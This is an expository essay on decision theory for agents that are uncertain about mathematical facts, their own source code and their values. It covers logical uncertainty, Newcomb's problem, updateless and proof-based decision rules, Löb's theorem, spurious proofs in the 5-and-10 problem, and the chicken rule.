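# How to decide when uncertain about mathematics, about oneself, or about one's own values

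## Three things an agent may not know

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose between actions. The standard theory handles uncertainty about the world well. An agent that does not know whether it will rain assigns a probability to each kind of weather, works out how good each action would be on average, and chooses the action with the best average. But the theory also assumes, usually without comment, that the agent knows every mathematical fact relevant to the choice, has a correct account of itself, and knows what it wants. People don't fully meet any of these assumptions, and no program that could actually run meets the first.

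Suppose an agent can buy a ticket that wins a case of wine if the googolth digit of pi is odd. Buying it means giving up 1 unit of utility (a number for how much the agent values an outcome), and the wine is worth 4 units. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) puts the record for computing pi at 314 trillion digits, a number with only fifteen figures. Computers can find digits beyond that record with an algorithm by David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe, which *Does Pi Conspire* (2024) mentions. It finds digits at a chosen place without finding the earlier ones, though in base 16 rather than base 10. But its running time grows with the distance, and a googol of steps is infeasible. So the agent assigns a probability of one half to "odd", calculates an expected gain of ½ × 4 − 1 = 1, and buys the ticket.

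Now suppose the seller keeps a program on file, runs it on the same offer, and packs the wine only if the program refuses. If the program is the agent's own and the agent buys, it gets an empty box whatever the digit is and loses 1 unit. If the program is another customer's and it refuses, the agent's expected gain from buying is still 1 unit. Unless the agent has its own source code to compare with the program on file, it has to guess which case it is in.

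The agent may also not know how much it values the wine. Perhaps it used to enjoy wine and now cannot tell whether it cares more about enjoyment or about staying sober. If it cares more about staying sober, the wine is worth −4, and the same bet is worth ½ × (−4) − 1 = −3. Computing the digit would not tell the agent which it cares about more, and reading the source code might not either, if no line of the code specifies a goal.

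### Logical and empirical uncertainty

Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about how the world is, such as which side of a coin is facing up in a closed box, and only observation can remove it. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, and more thinking could remove it. Anyone who knows the definition of pi, for example, already has all the information needed to determine its googolth digit. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gives the example of a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program written in it but not what the program will output. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an agent that has identified the one true mathematical description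 of its universe but is still unsure of most of what that description implies.

People routinely handle this sort of ignorance fairly well. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Qiaochu Yuan (2016) gives each possible value of a far-off digit of pi a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. A reasonable probability that a large, untested number N is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 2,300 if N has a thousand digits. The ordinary rules of probability forbid these assignments, even though they look like ordinary probabilities.

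Yuan lays out the rules in a form that applies to mathematical statements. A probability assignment P is coherent if it meets these conditions:

- A trivially true statement has probability 1.
- Equivalent statements have the same probability.
- For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Suppose the agent is certain of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Given those axioms, any theorem of PA is equivalent to a trivial truth, because both hold whenever the axioms do. The second condition then requires the agent to give the theorem probability 1, however long its proof. Finding the googolth digit of pi is a finite calculation, so PA proves either that the digit is odd or that it is even. A coherent agent must therefore give "odd" a probability of 1 or 0, not one half.

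The assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows is called logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage complained, in a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking took up, that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even when the computing costs more than the prize. The difficulty also arises outside mathematics. Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that an agent must know what a hypothesis implies in order to test it against evidence. A forecaster who has the right equations for the weather but cannot solve them cannot tell how strongly a dry day counts against them.

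In *reasoning under computational limitations*, posted to a mailing list, the computer scientist Wei Dai (1999) gave a puzzle that shows what the rules rule out. A universe holds twenty people. Ten of them carry the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and the other ten all carry the 100!-th digit of pi (100! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100). You see your own number, say 7, and have to guess the digit. Dai thought 7 was the natural guess and asked what principle could justify it. Suppose each digit starts with probability 1/10 and you are equally likely to be any of the twenty people. Eleven people carry a 7 if the digit is 7, and one does if it isn't, so seeing a 7 raises the probability that the digit is 7 from 1/10 to 11/(11 + 9), or 55 percent. This sensible calculation gives nine impossible values of the digit a positive probability, but a coherent agent gives the true digit probability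 1 from the start, and seeing a number can't change that.

The forum post *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* argues that logical uncertainty needs no special treatment, because a digit of pi is like a coin in an opaque box. A device that sees through the box would reveal the coin, just as a big enough computer would reveal the digit, and in both cases the probability describes what the agent lacks. The post criticizes a well-known argument against assigning probability one half to each parity of the digit. According to that argument, one of the parities is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that the bettor wins $1 billion, so an agent that gives it probability one half must value the bet at $500 million or more. The argument is weak because an agent that can't compute the digit doesn't know which parity has the absurd consequences, and so has no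 reason to add a billion dollars to either side.

The post seems right about a single digit. Its critics have a better case when one mathematical fact has to serve as evidence about another. An agent that learns a coin shows heads can consider the possible worlds in which it does and ask what else is true in them. No consistent world has a different digit of pi, so there is no obvious way to work out what else would be true if the digit were different. For the same reason, it is unclear what probability to give 1 = 2 on the assumption that 7 = 11. Another commenter raised a difficulty specific to decisions. An agent facing empirical uncertainty can reason for as long as it likes without making new observations, but reasoning about mathematics itself reveals new mathematical facts, including ones the agent did not set out to learn. This makes it hard to say what the agent knew when it chose.

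One participant proposed a modest fix, requiring probability 1 only for statements the agent knows and extending the requirement to others as it learns more. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough, because if an agent starts from computable probabilities and updates on each new proof, its beliefs can swing back and forth without settling. Logical induction, a later method that treats probabilities as prices in a betting market, avoids this problem but has some drawbacks.

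### What the agent is supposed to maximize

The average in the wine bet is an expected utility. For an action a, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given a, and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, almost all decision theories agree that this is the quantity to maximize, but they disagree about how to calculate the probability of an outcome given an action.

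Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which that matters. An agent faces two closed boxes and may take both or only the second. Box 1 always holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor foresaw, before the game, that the agent would take only box 2, and otherwise it is empty. Under causal decision theory, the agent treats the contents as fixed, since the prediction has already been made, and takes both boxes because that brings $1,000 more whatever box 2 holds. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its choice as evidence about the contents and takes only box 2, because agents that do so leave with $1,000,000 and agents that take both leave with $1,000. The wine seller who holds a copy of the agent's program is such a predictor, and an agent that doesn't know its own program can't tell whether it is in Newcomb's problem.

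Predictors also make it useful to judge whole policies rather than single acts. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum where much of this literature began, gives an example of why choosing a policy can beat choosing an action. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent that picks its answer after seeing heads, and expects that it would have said "$10" on tails, does best to say "$10". An agent that compares whole policies chooses "$20 on both", which pays $20, because "$10 on both" pays $10 and the two mixed policies pay nothing. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, recommends the policy that looks best from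 the agent's prior beliefs.

### Proofs about proofs, and programs that contain themselves

Some models of choice have the agent reason by proof instead of probabilities, usually in Peano arithmetic (PA). PA's axioms are about numbers, but we can give every formula a code number and then write "there is a proof of S in PA" as a statement of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate this statement as □S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes a logic for studying what theories like PA can express about their own provability.

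It is tempting to think that PA should prove, for every statement S, that if S is provable then S is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb found in the 1950s, says otherwise: if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA proves S. In symbols,

□(□S → S) → □S

Löb's theorem means that PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can prove S itself. Let S be "the googolth digit of pi is odd", and suppose that the digit is even and that PA is consistent (it proves no contradiction). Then PA can't prove S, so it can't prove "if S is provable, then S is true" either. An agent that reasons in PA therefore can't first establish that any proof about the digit would be reliable and then look for a proof. This restriction seems harmless for digits of pi, but it is much less harmless when S is about what the agent itself will do, because an agent that acts on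 proofs can make such a statement true by finding a proof of it.

For that to happen, the agent needs some way to refer to itself. A program that simply included its own full text would seem to need a copy of the copy, and so on forever. Quining avoids this regress and lets a program contain or reproduce its own source code. The program has two parts, a passage of text and an instruction that uses the passage twice, once as it stands and once in quotation marks. An English version is: write out this phrase and then write it again in quotation marks, "write out this phrase and then write it again in quotation marks". Whoever follows the instruction produces the whole sentence. The Diagonal Lemma, a result in logic, similarly lets sentences of PA refer to themselves.

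Quining gives an agent its own source code, but the agent may still not know what the code will produce, since a program that fits on a page can take centuries to run. The agent then has a perfect self-description but is logically uncertain about itself. An agent that lacks its source code is instead uncertain about which program it is, which it might learn by observation.

### Slepnev's questions

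In May 2015, Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy hosted a conference on agents that predict their own decisions, which CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* describes as a meeting of philosophers and computer scientists. MIRI (2015) lists a talk by Vladimir Slepnev, then at Google. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, he set aside human psychology and efficient algorithms and asked what the correct decision would be, "never mind the reasoning cost".

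The talk starts with a very simple decision, whether to say yes to an offer of chocolate. Slepnev represents the agent and the universe as two mathematical objects, A and U. Both are deterministic, the description of U contains the description of A, and A knows both descriptions in full. In the main version, A and U are sentences of Peano arithmetic, and the agent says yes if it can prove that saying yes leads to chocolate.

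None of the three doubts about the wine arises in this setting. The agent has no limit on the length of its proofs, so it can work out a digit of pi. The Diagonal Lemma gives it its own definition. Its values are part of the rule, which has no step where it could question whether it wants the money. In Slepnev's treatment of Newcomb's problem, the agent first looks for a proof that some action wins both prizes, then for one that wins the million, then for one that wins the thousand.

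Slepnev's closing slide lists what the model leaves out. Some of the omissions concern game theory, such as what happens when several agents prove things about each other. The other three, listed under "From perfect certainty to uncertainty", are how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, its self-description, and its values.

The questions are harder to separate than the slide suggests. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, a logically omniscient agent that has its own source code should already know what it will do, which makes it awkward to ask what would happen if it did something else. Removing its omniscience does not always solve this problem, since a limited agent may still work out its action before it acts. They also note that an agent may not fully understand its own goals and may be unable to write out exactly what it wants. The ticket buyer could be unsure whether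 the wine is a prize because its self-description leaves out an answer that is in its code, or because nothing in its code settles the question.

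## Choosing by proof when everything is known

Two short formulas state the whole of Slepnev's chocolate example. Let A be a sentence that is true if the agent says yes, and U a sentence that is true if it gets chocolate. Write → for "if ... then", ↔ for "exactly when" and ¬ for "not". Then:

U ↔ A

A ↔ □(A → U)

The first line is the offer, and the second is the agent's rule, where □ means "PA proves that". The definitions are circular, but A refers to itself and to U only inside the statement about provability, through their code numbers, so the Diagonal Lemma guarantees that such sentences exist.

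PA proves U ↔ A, because that is the definition of U, so PA also proves A → U. This means that □(A → U) is true, which makes A true, so the agent says yes. U is then true as well, so the agent gets its chocolate.

Slepnev then reverses the offer, so that the agent gets chocolate only for saying no:

U ↔ ¬A

A ↔ □(A → U)

Putting ¬A in place of U turns A → U into A → ¬A. This is equivalent to ¬A, because a sentence that implies its own negation must be false, so the second line becomes A ↔ □¬A. The agent says yes exactly when PA proves that it says no. Suppose PA did prove ¬A. PA can check any actual proof, so it would also prove □¬A, and therefore A, which contradicts ¬A. If PA is consistent, there is no such proof, so A is false and U is true. The agent says no and again gets its chocolate.

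The agent follows the same rule both times and gives whichever answer the offer rewards. A slide by Slepnev reads, "It feels like A is trying to make U true". This is odd because A and U are sentences about numbers, and their truth is as fixed as that of 2 + 2 = 4. *Controlling Constant Programs* discusses the same oddity for programs. A control problem normally has a variable to set and a formula for how the outcome depends on it, but here the "controlled" program takes no input. The outcome depends on the action only in the sense that the agent can prove implications from one to the other.

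Even an agent with full knowledge of itself may be unable to prove beforehand what it will do. With the reversed offer, A is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove ¬A, although ¬A is true and the agent says no. With the original offer, PA does prove A, but this does no harm because the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

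### The general rule

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the rule for any finite number of actions and outcomes. The agent has a list of actions and a list of outcomes ordered from best to worst.

1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the actions in order. For each one, check whether PA proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome results". Take the first action for which it does.
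3. If no action passes, move to the next-best outcome and go through the actions again.
4. If no outcome is left, take a default action, such as the first on the list.

In provability logic this rule goes by the name of modal UDT.

Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal decision theorist gives the other program some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the theorist defects.

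The proof-based agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to the outcome 3. There is none for cooperating, because the other program would cooperate too and the result would be 2, and none for defecting, because both would then defect and get 1. The agent then looks for a proof that some action leads to 2. Two copies of one program give the same output, so PA proves that cooperating leads to 2, and the agent cooperates without taking the other program's payoff into account.

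### Newcomb's problem

For Newcomb's problem, Slepnev uses four sentences. A is true if the agent takes only box 2, and P is true if the predictor foresaw that it would. B1 is true if the agent gets the $1,000, and B2 if it gets the $1,000,000. The problem is then:

P ↔ A

B1 ↔ ¬A

B2 ↔ P

The best outcome is both prizes, so the agent first looks for a proof that taking one box wins both. PA proves A → ¬B1 from the second line, so if it also proved that A leads to both prizes, it would prove ¬A. But finding such a proof would make the agent take one box, and PA could verify that, so PA would also prove A. If PA is consistent, the search fails.

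Next the agent looks for a proof that taking both boxes wins both prizes. The first and third lines give ¬A → ¬B2, so this proof would also prove A. An agent that found it would take both boxes, making A false, so PA would have proved a false statement. Assuming that PA proves only true statements (a stronger assumption than consistency), this search fails too.

The next-best outcome is the million alone, and the agent again first considers taking one box. A implies P, which implies B2, and A also implies ¬B1. PA proves this in a few lines, so the agent takes only box 2 and gets $1,000,000, without going on to look for a way to win the thousand.

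The two failed searches above need attention because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. A proof that the agent won't take some action therefore also proves that the action would win both prizes, or have any other result. Such spurious proofs mislead some proof-searching agents.

Slepnev had reached the same result earlier with programs, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), from an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov. In that model, the universe is a program of a few lines that calls the agent twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. One can prove from the universe's code, without looking inside the agent, that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. The agent searches for the exact payoff of each action and takes the one with the highest payoff. It needs an extra rule to prevent spurious proofs.

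None of this is likely to persuade a defender of taking both boxes. The defender treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, but the line P ↔ A rules that out, because in every case consistent with it the prediction matches the act. So the derivation shows that one-boxing follows when "what would happen if" means "what provably follows from". It does not settle whether the phrase should mean that, which Soares and Fallenstein say is "not obvious".

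### Coin tosses and policies

The same search can handle some kinds of chance. Slepnev's example adapts a 1997 problem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein about an absent-minded driver. To get home, the driver has to continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second, but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. At each intersection, the driver sees the result of a coin toss and may act on it.

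Sentence A1 is true if the driver continues on heads, and sentence A2 is true if the driver continues on tails. There are four equally likely pairs of tosses. If both tosses are the same, the driver does the same thing twice and never gets home. With heads first and tails second, the driver gets home if A1 is true and A2 is false. With tails first and heads second, the driver gets home if A2 is true and A1 is false. The agent looks for a choice of A1 and A2 that provably gets the driver home in all four cases, then in three, then in two, then in one. It finds one only at the last stage, "continue on heads, exit on tails", which gives a 1 in 4 chance of getting home. No choice could do better, because a driver who continues with probability q gets home with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4.

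The agent's choice there was already a small policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, have the agent search through policies in general. In one of their cases, a researcher who can predict a wealthy program perfectly from its original source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The proof-based agent starts with the best outcome, losing nothing. It can't prove that the policy of paying leads there. But if its policy is to refuse, the researcher will foresee this and not release the virus, so PA proves that refusing costs nothing, and the agent refuses.

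### Three ways to write the model

The earlier version of this model used programs. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the agent is a Python function that returns an action, and the world is another function that calls the agent and returns a utility. A program that looks for a proof may search forever if there isn't one. One remedy is to give the program a provability oracle, an imaginary device that always determines correctly whether PA proves a given statement. According to Slepnev, programs with such an oracle are equivalent to the model built from sentences of PA, and programs that check every proof up to some fixed length are "almost" equivalent. The length-limited programs could actually run, but the limit is an arbitrary number in the agent's code.

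The remaining version uses provability logic, often called GL after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters for sentences, the ordinary connectives and □. Unlike PA's formulas, they can't express "for every number". Slepnev relies on the logician Robert Solovay's theorem that GL captures everything PA proves about provability that can be stated in this language.

A decision problem in GL is a set of equations like those for the chocolate, and solving it means finding a fixed point. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, covers any equation p ↔ F(p) in which every p on the right is inside a □. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an equation always has a solution that doesn't contain p, an algorithm can find it, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. One of the encyclopedia's examples of F(p) is □(p →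 q), which is Slepnev's rule for the chocolate. If q doesn't depend on p, the solution is □q. Substituting □q for p gives □q ↔ □(□q → q), whose right-to-left direction is Löb's theorem. So an agent that will get the same thing whatever it answers says yes exactly when PA proves that it will get the chocolate.

The condition about □ is essential because, if the agent could copy the truth value of U directly, the reversed offer would give A ↔ U and U ↔ ¬A, which no pair of sentences satisfies. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a 2015 tutorial on turning such programs into formulas, explains the condition by noting that the agent can't run the universe that contains it and has to reason about that universe instead. The universe program can run the agent and use the result, so A can appear in U's equation without a □.

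Uniqueness also matters, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows. The paper's program FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself, although the equation for that game, A ↔ □A, may seem consistent with defection too. PA proves □A → A, so by Löb's theorem it proves A. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to Slepnev.

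For equations like these, a computer can work out what the agent does without searching for proofs. It evaluates the sentences in stages, numbered from 0, and counts □S as true at a stage if S was true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every □S counts as true there. In the reversed offer, where A ↔ □¬A, this makes A true at stage 0. Because ¬A was false at stage 0, □¬A is false at every later stage, and so is A. Newcomb's problem takes one stage longer.

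| Stage | Chocolate for "yes" | Chocolate for "no" | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | one box |
| 1 | yes | no | both boxes |
| 2 | yes | no | one box |
| 3 and later | yes | no | one box |

If PA proves only true statements, the answer that lasts is the agent's real answer. The procedure always ends, because once □S has become false it can never become true again. Equations with ten boxed statements therefore allow at most ten changes, and if no boxed statement changes from one stage to the next, none ever will. This makes the version in provability logic decidable, meaning that a program can always settle the question in finite time, although no program can do this for every sentence of arithmetic. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula can still take a very long time, since the problem is PSPACE-complete (as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable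 amount of memory). But the formulas for small decision problems are short, and *A primer on provability logic* reports that a program for pairs of agents like FairBot was fast enough to check the examples in the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

### What the agent has to know

Before this work, much of the case for one-boxing, or for cooperating with a copy, rested on verbal argument. The proof-based rule turns it into a calculation that someone can check. Given its own code and the universe's, the agent can find its copies through proofs, without being told where they are. A program in another programming language counts as a copy if PA can prove that it always gives the same output as the agent. In the 2011 version, Slepnev adds that the agent always takes the action that its formal system proves to be best, if there is one.

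Even so, knowing everything can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, also from Slepnev, in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a very good predictor and writes 9. The agent can simulate the human completely, so it proves that writing 1 earns $1 and that any higher number earns nothing. It therefore writes 1, which is the best reply to 9, but the human wrote 9 only because the agent was sure to predict it.

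The model also needs the right equations to start from. The line P ↔ A tells the agent that the predictor is perfect, and the model assumes that the driver's coin is fair. Soares and Fallenstein note that the rule has trouble in environments with real randomness, where PA may not be able to prove any outcome for an action.

The wine ticket shows how much this method depends on an unlimited supply of proofs. An agent with a provability oracle buys the ticket if the digit is odd and refuses if it is even, without using a probability of one half. An agent limited to proofs that a real computer could find finds no proof that buying leads to a gain of 3, the value of the wine less the price. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so it refuses, turning down a bet with an expected gain of 1.

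## Valid proofs that lead to bad choices

Soares and Fallenstein show that spurious proofs mislead the proof-based rule when it evaluates certain other programs. Such proofs can assign any result to an action the program doesn't take. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always picks Low. PA proves that the program doesn't pick Med, so it also proves "if the program picks Med, the outcome is worth 3". If the rule checks Med before High, it returns Med as the program's best action.

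An agent that reasons about itself faces a greater danger, because acting on a misleading proof can make the proof's assumption true. The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem, in which one action yields 5, the other yields 10, and nothing else is at stake.

### How an agent proves its way to the smaller prize

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out the danger, and Slepnev built an agent that falls into it in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The example has three programs:

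- The universe U runs the agent and returns 5 if the agent takes action 1, and 10 otherwise.
- The proof searcher Q looks for a proof and gives it to the agent.
- The agent A checks the proof. If it is valid and shows that some action a yields exactly u, and that not taking a yields at most u, the agent takes a. If not, the agent decides in some other way.

The agent's test looks reasonable, since the agent acts only on a valid proof that no alternative is better. A proof can't be long enough to contain a statement that quotes the whole proof, so Q has to be a separate program, which lets the statement refer to "the output of Q".

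Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the following statement, X:

*If the agent takes action 1, U returns 5, and if the agent does not take action 1, U returns at most 5.*

The second half looks false, because the other action pays 10. X mentions Q and Q mentions X, which quining makes possible. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Q goes through every proof, so it finds a proof of X and gives it to the agent.
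3. The proof is valid and has the required form, with a = 1 and u = 5, so the agent takes action 1.
4. U returns 5, which makes the first half of X true.
5. Because the agent has taken action 1, the condition in the second half of X is false, so the second half is true too.
6. Therefore, if PA proves X, X is true. PA can verify this by following the code of the three programs.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

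So Q finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. The proof of X is valid, but X is true only because the agent acted on the proof.

A comment on *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* attributes the problem to the proof searcher, Q, ignoring ordinary proofs, such as the one that the other action yields 10, and to the agent acting on whatever Q finds. Such a searcher can lead the agent to any action using only valid arguments.

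### Harmless-looking search orders

Slepnev designed Q to mislead, but an ordinary design choice can have the same effect. Suppose U does a long calculation before it returns 10. The ordinary proof that the other action is better must cover that calculation, so it gets longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays the same length because it doesn't cover what U does when the agent takes the other action. A programmer who wants a fast agent might have it start with the actions likely to have short proofs, and it could then find the spurious proof first. If U returned 0 after the long calculation, the same agent could take the right action because of a spurious proof, and testing its choices would not reveal the problem.

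Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly which search orders are dangerous for a simple kind of agent. The agent has a provability oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each action. For each action, it stores the first payoff on the list that PA proves, and it takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Suppose the list for taking 5 starts with 5, and the list for taking 10 starts with 0. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10, then PA also proves that taking 10 would pay 0. The agent therefore stores 0 for taking 10 and 5 for taking 5, so it takes 5. This means that if PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10, the agent doesn't take 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it doesn't, and the agent gets 5.

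This argument depends on the order of the list. If the agent tried 10 first for taking 10, it would find the ordinary proof and store 10. Benson-Tilsen assumes that payoffs depend only on the action and that PA can prove the true payoff of each action. Under these assumptions, the choice depends only on the true payoffs, the payoff the agent tries first for each action, and how it breaks ties. For the 5-and-10 problem, the theorem gives these results:

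| Tried first for taking 5 | Tried first for taking 10 | Ties go to | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | either | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | either | 10 |

In the middle two rows, the agent gets either the full amount or half of it, depending on a tie-breaking rule that seems irrelevant because the true payoffs are not tied. Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. For every action, the agent has to start with the best payoff possible at all (or with an imaginary payoff better than any real one).

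### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov had already found a remedy, which the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses as its first step. Before looking at payoffs, the agent searches, for each action, for a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe", and it is now known as the chicken rule.

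If PA proves only true statements, it can't prove that the agent won't take an action, because the rule would then make the agent take it. So the rule never comes into effect, and the agent can't derive a false payoff from such a proof. In the 5-and-10 problem, a proof in PA that the agent doesn't take 10 would make the agent take 10, so the first step of the argument fails and no longer supplies the premise that Löb's theorem requires.

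Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. And the rule is hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities, which have a similar problem when they assign probability zero to an action.

An agent using the proof-based rule described earlier gets the same protection without a separate rule, because it first checks every action for a proof that it leads to the best outcome. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take some action a. PA then also proves, vacuously, that a leads to the best outcome, so the agent's search ends at this first stage. Since PA proves only true statements, the agent doesn't take a. It takes another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and it gets that outcome. If PA doesn't rule out any action, the proofs the agent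 finds describe real consequences.

*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) gives a version that collects all provable implications and acts on the one with the best outcome. The post first suggested that spurious implications were unprovable in this version. Fallenstein replied that some can be provable but are harmless. For example, an agent that takes 10 may also have a proof that taking 5 would have given it 10, but it still gets 10. Abram Demski said the search contains an implicit chicken rule, since a proof that the agent won't take an action makes that action look as good as possible.

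*A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018) independently arrived at nearly the same repair. Its agent looks for every function from actions to payoffs that PA proves correct, and gives each action the highest payoff that any of these functions assigns it. The function "5 pays 5, 10 pays 0" can no longer mislead the agent, because PA also proves the true function correct.

### An action that is best unless PA rules it out

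Even with this protection, the proof-based rule can choose badly. In a problem that Fallenstein devised, action 2 always leads to a middling outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. Let A be true if the agent takes action 1 and false if it takes action 2:

Best ↔ A ∧ ¬□¬A

Middle ↔ ¬A

Worst ↔ A ∧ □¬A

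Here ∧ means "and". Action 1 seems clearly right. Taking it makes ¬A false, so if PA proves only true statements, it can't prove ¬A, and the penalty never applies. A program that takes action 1 without any reasoning gets the best outcome.

The proof-based agent takes action 2. To see why, let S be the statement A → □¬A, "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't". Löb's theorem shows that PA proves S:

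1. Suppose PA proves S. Then, by the definition of Worst, PA proves A → Worst.
2. PA always proves ¬A → Middle, so the agent's search ends there at the latest. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if PA proves A → Best or A → Middle.
3. Suppose the agent does take action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome and also that it leads to a better one. Only one outcome can occur, so PA proves ¬A.
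4. So if PA proves S, then A → □¬A, which is S itself. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.

PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. If the agent took action 1 anyway, S would imply that PA proves a false statement, ¬A. So the agent takes action 2 and gets the middling outcome.

Evaluating sentences in stages gives the same answer. The agent takes action 1 at stage 0, where □¬A counts as true and action 1 therefore has the worst outcome. It takes action 2 at every later stage.

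This failure differs from the 5-and-10 problem because PA never proves ¬A. If it did, it would also prove A → Best, and the agent would take action 1. The protection against spurious proofs works, but in situations consistent with PA's axioms, the agent takes action 1 only when PA "proves" that it won't and the implicit chicken rule makes it take the action anyway. This problem penalizes exactly those situations.

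The agent also gets no warning, because it can prove one definite outcome for each action and picks the action with the better one. An agent that adds "PA is consistent" to its axioms takes action 1, provided the penalty still depends on what PA alone can prove. If the penalty instead depends on what the agent's stronger system can prove, the problem returns.

### Limits on proof length

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, so one might hope that a limit would block the self-fulfilling ones. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that large limits don't. Write □ₙS for "S has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as the length limit in a program. Critch's theorem concerns a computable function f that grows fast enough. If PA proves, for every k,

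□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

then there is some number beyond which PA proves p(k) for every k.

Critch applies this to a version of FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. For large enough k, two copies still cooperate. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first.

The same mechanism can harm an agent in the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose Q searches only proofs of up to k characters. If Q finds a proof of X, the agent still makes X true, so the theorem's premise still holds. A single general proof covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds roughly as many characters as k has digits. For large k, the resulting proof is much shorter than k characters, so Q finds it. A very small limit would block this proof, but it might block useful proofs too.

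How the agent uses its proofs matters more than the limit. Fallenstein's December 2013 workshop note, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, compares two kinds of agent that don't look for the best possible action. A satisficer takes an action if it can prove that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. It needs a proof only about the action it takes, so a valid proof can't mislead it. A "meliorizer" has a default action and switches only if it proves that another action pays more. Even if its default is the better action, taking 10, it can prove that taking 5 pays 5 and that taking 10 would pay 1. It then takes 5, which makes the statement about 10 true.

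*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that searches for a limited time for proofs that an action pays at least some amount, then takes the action with the highest proven minimum. If PA proves only true statements, the agent receives at least that minimum. In the 5-and-10 problem, a spurious proof that taking 10 pays at least 0 does no harm once the agent has also found the ordinary proof that it pays at least 10. The discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10* left open whether the problem comes back when the agent searches all proofs up to some length. It doesn't if the limit is long enough to include the ordinary proof, because the highest proven minimum is then at least 10. If the limit is too short, the agent may still take 5.

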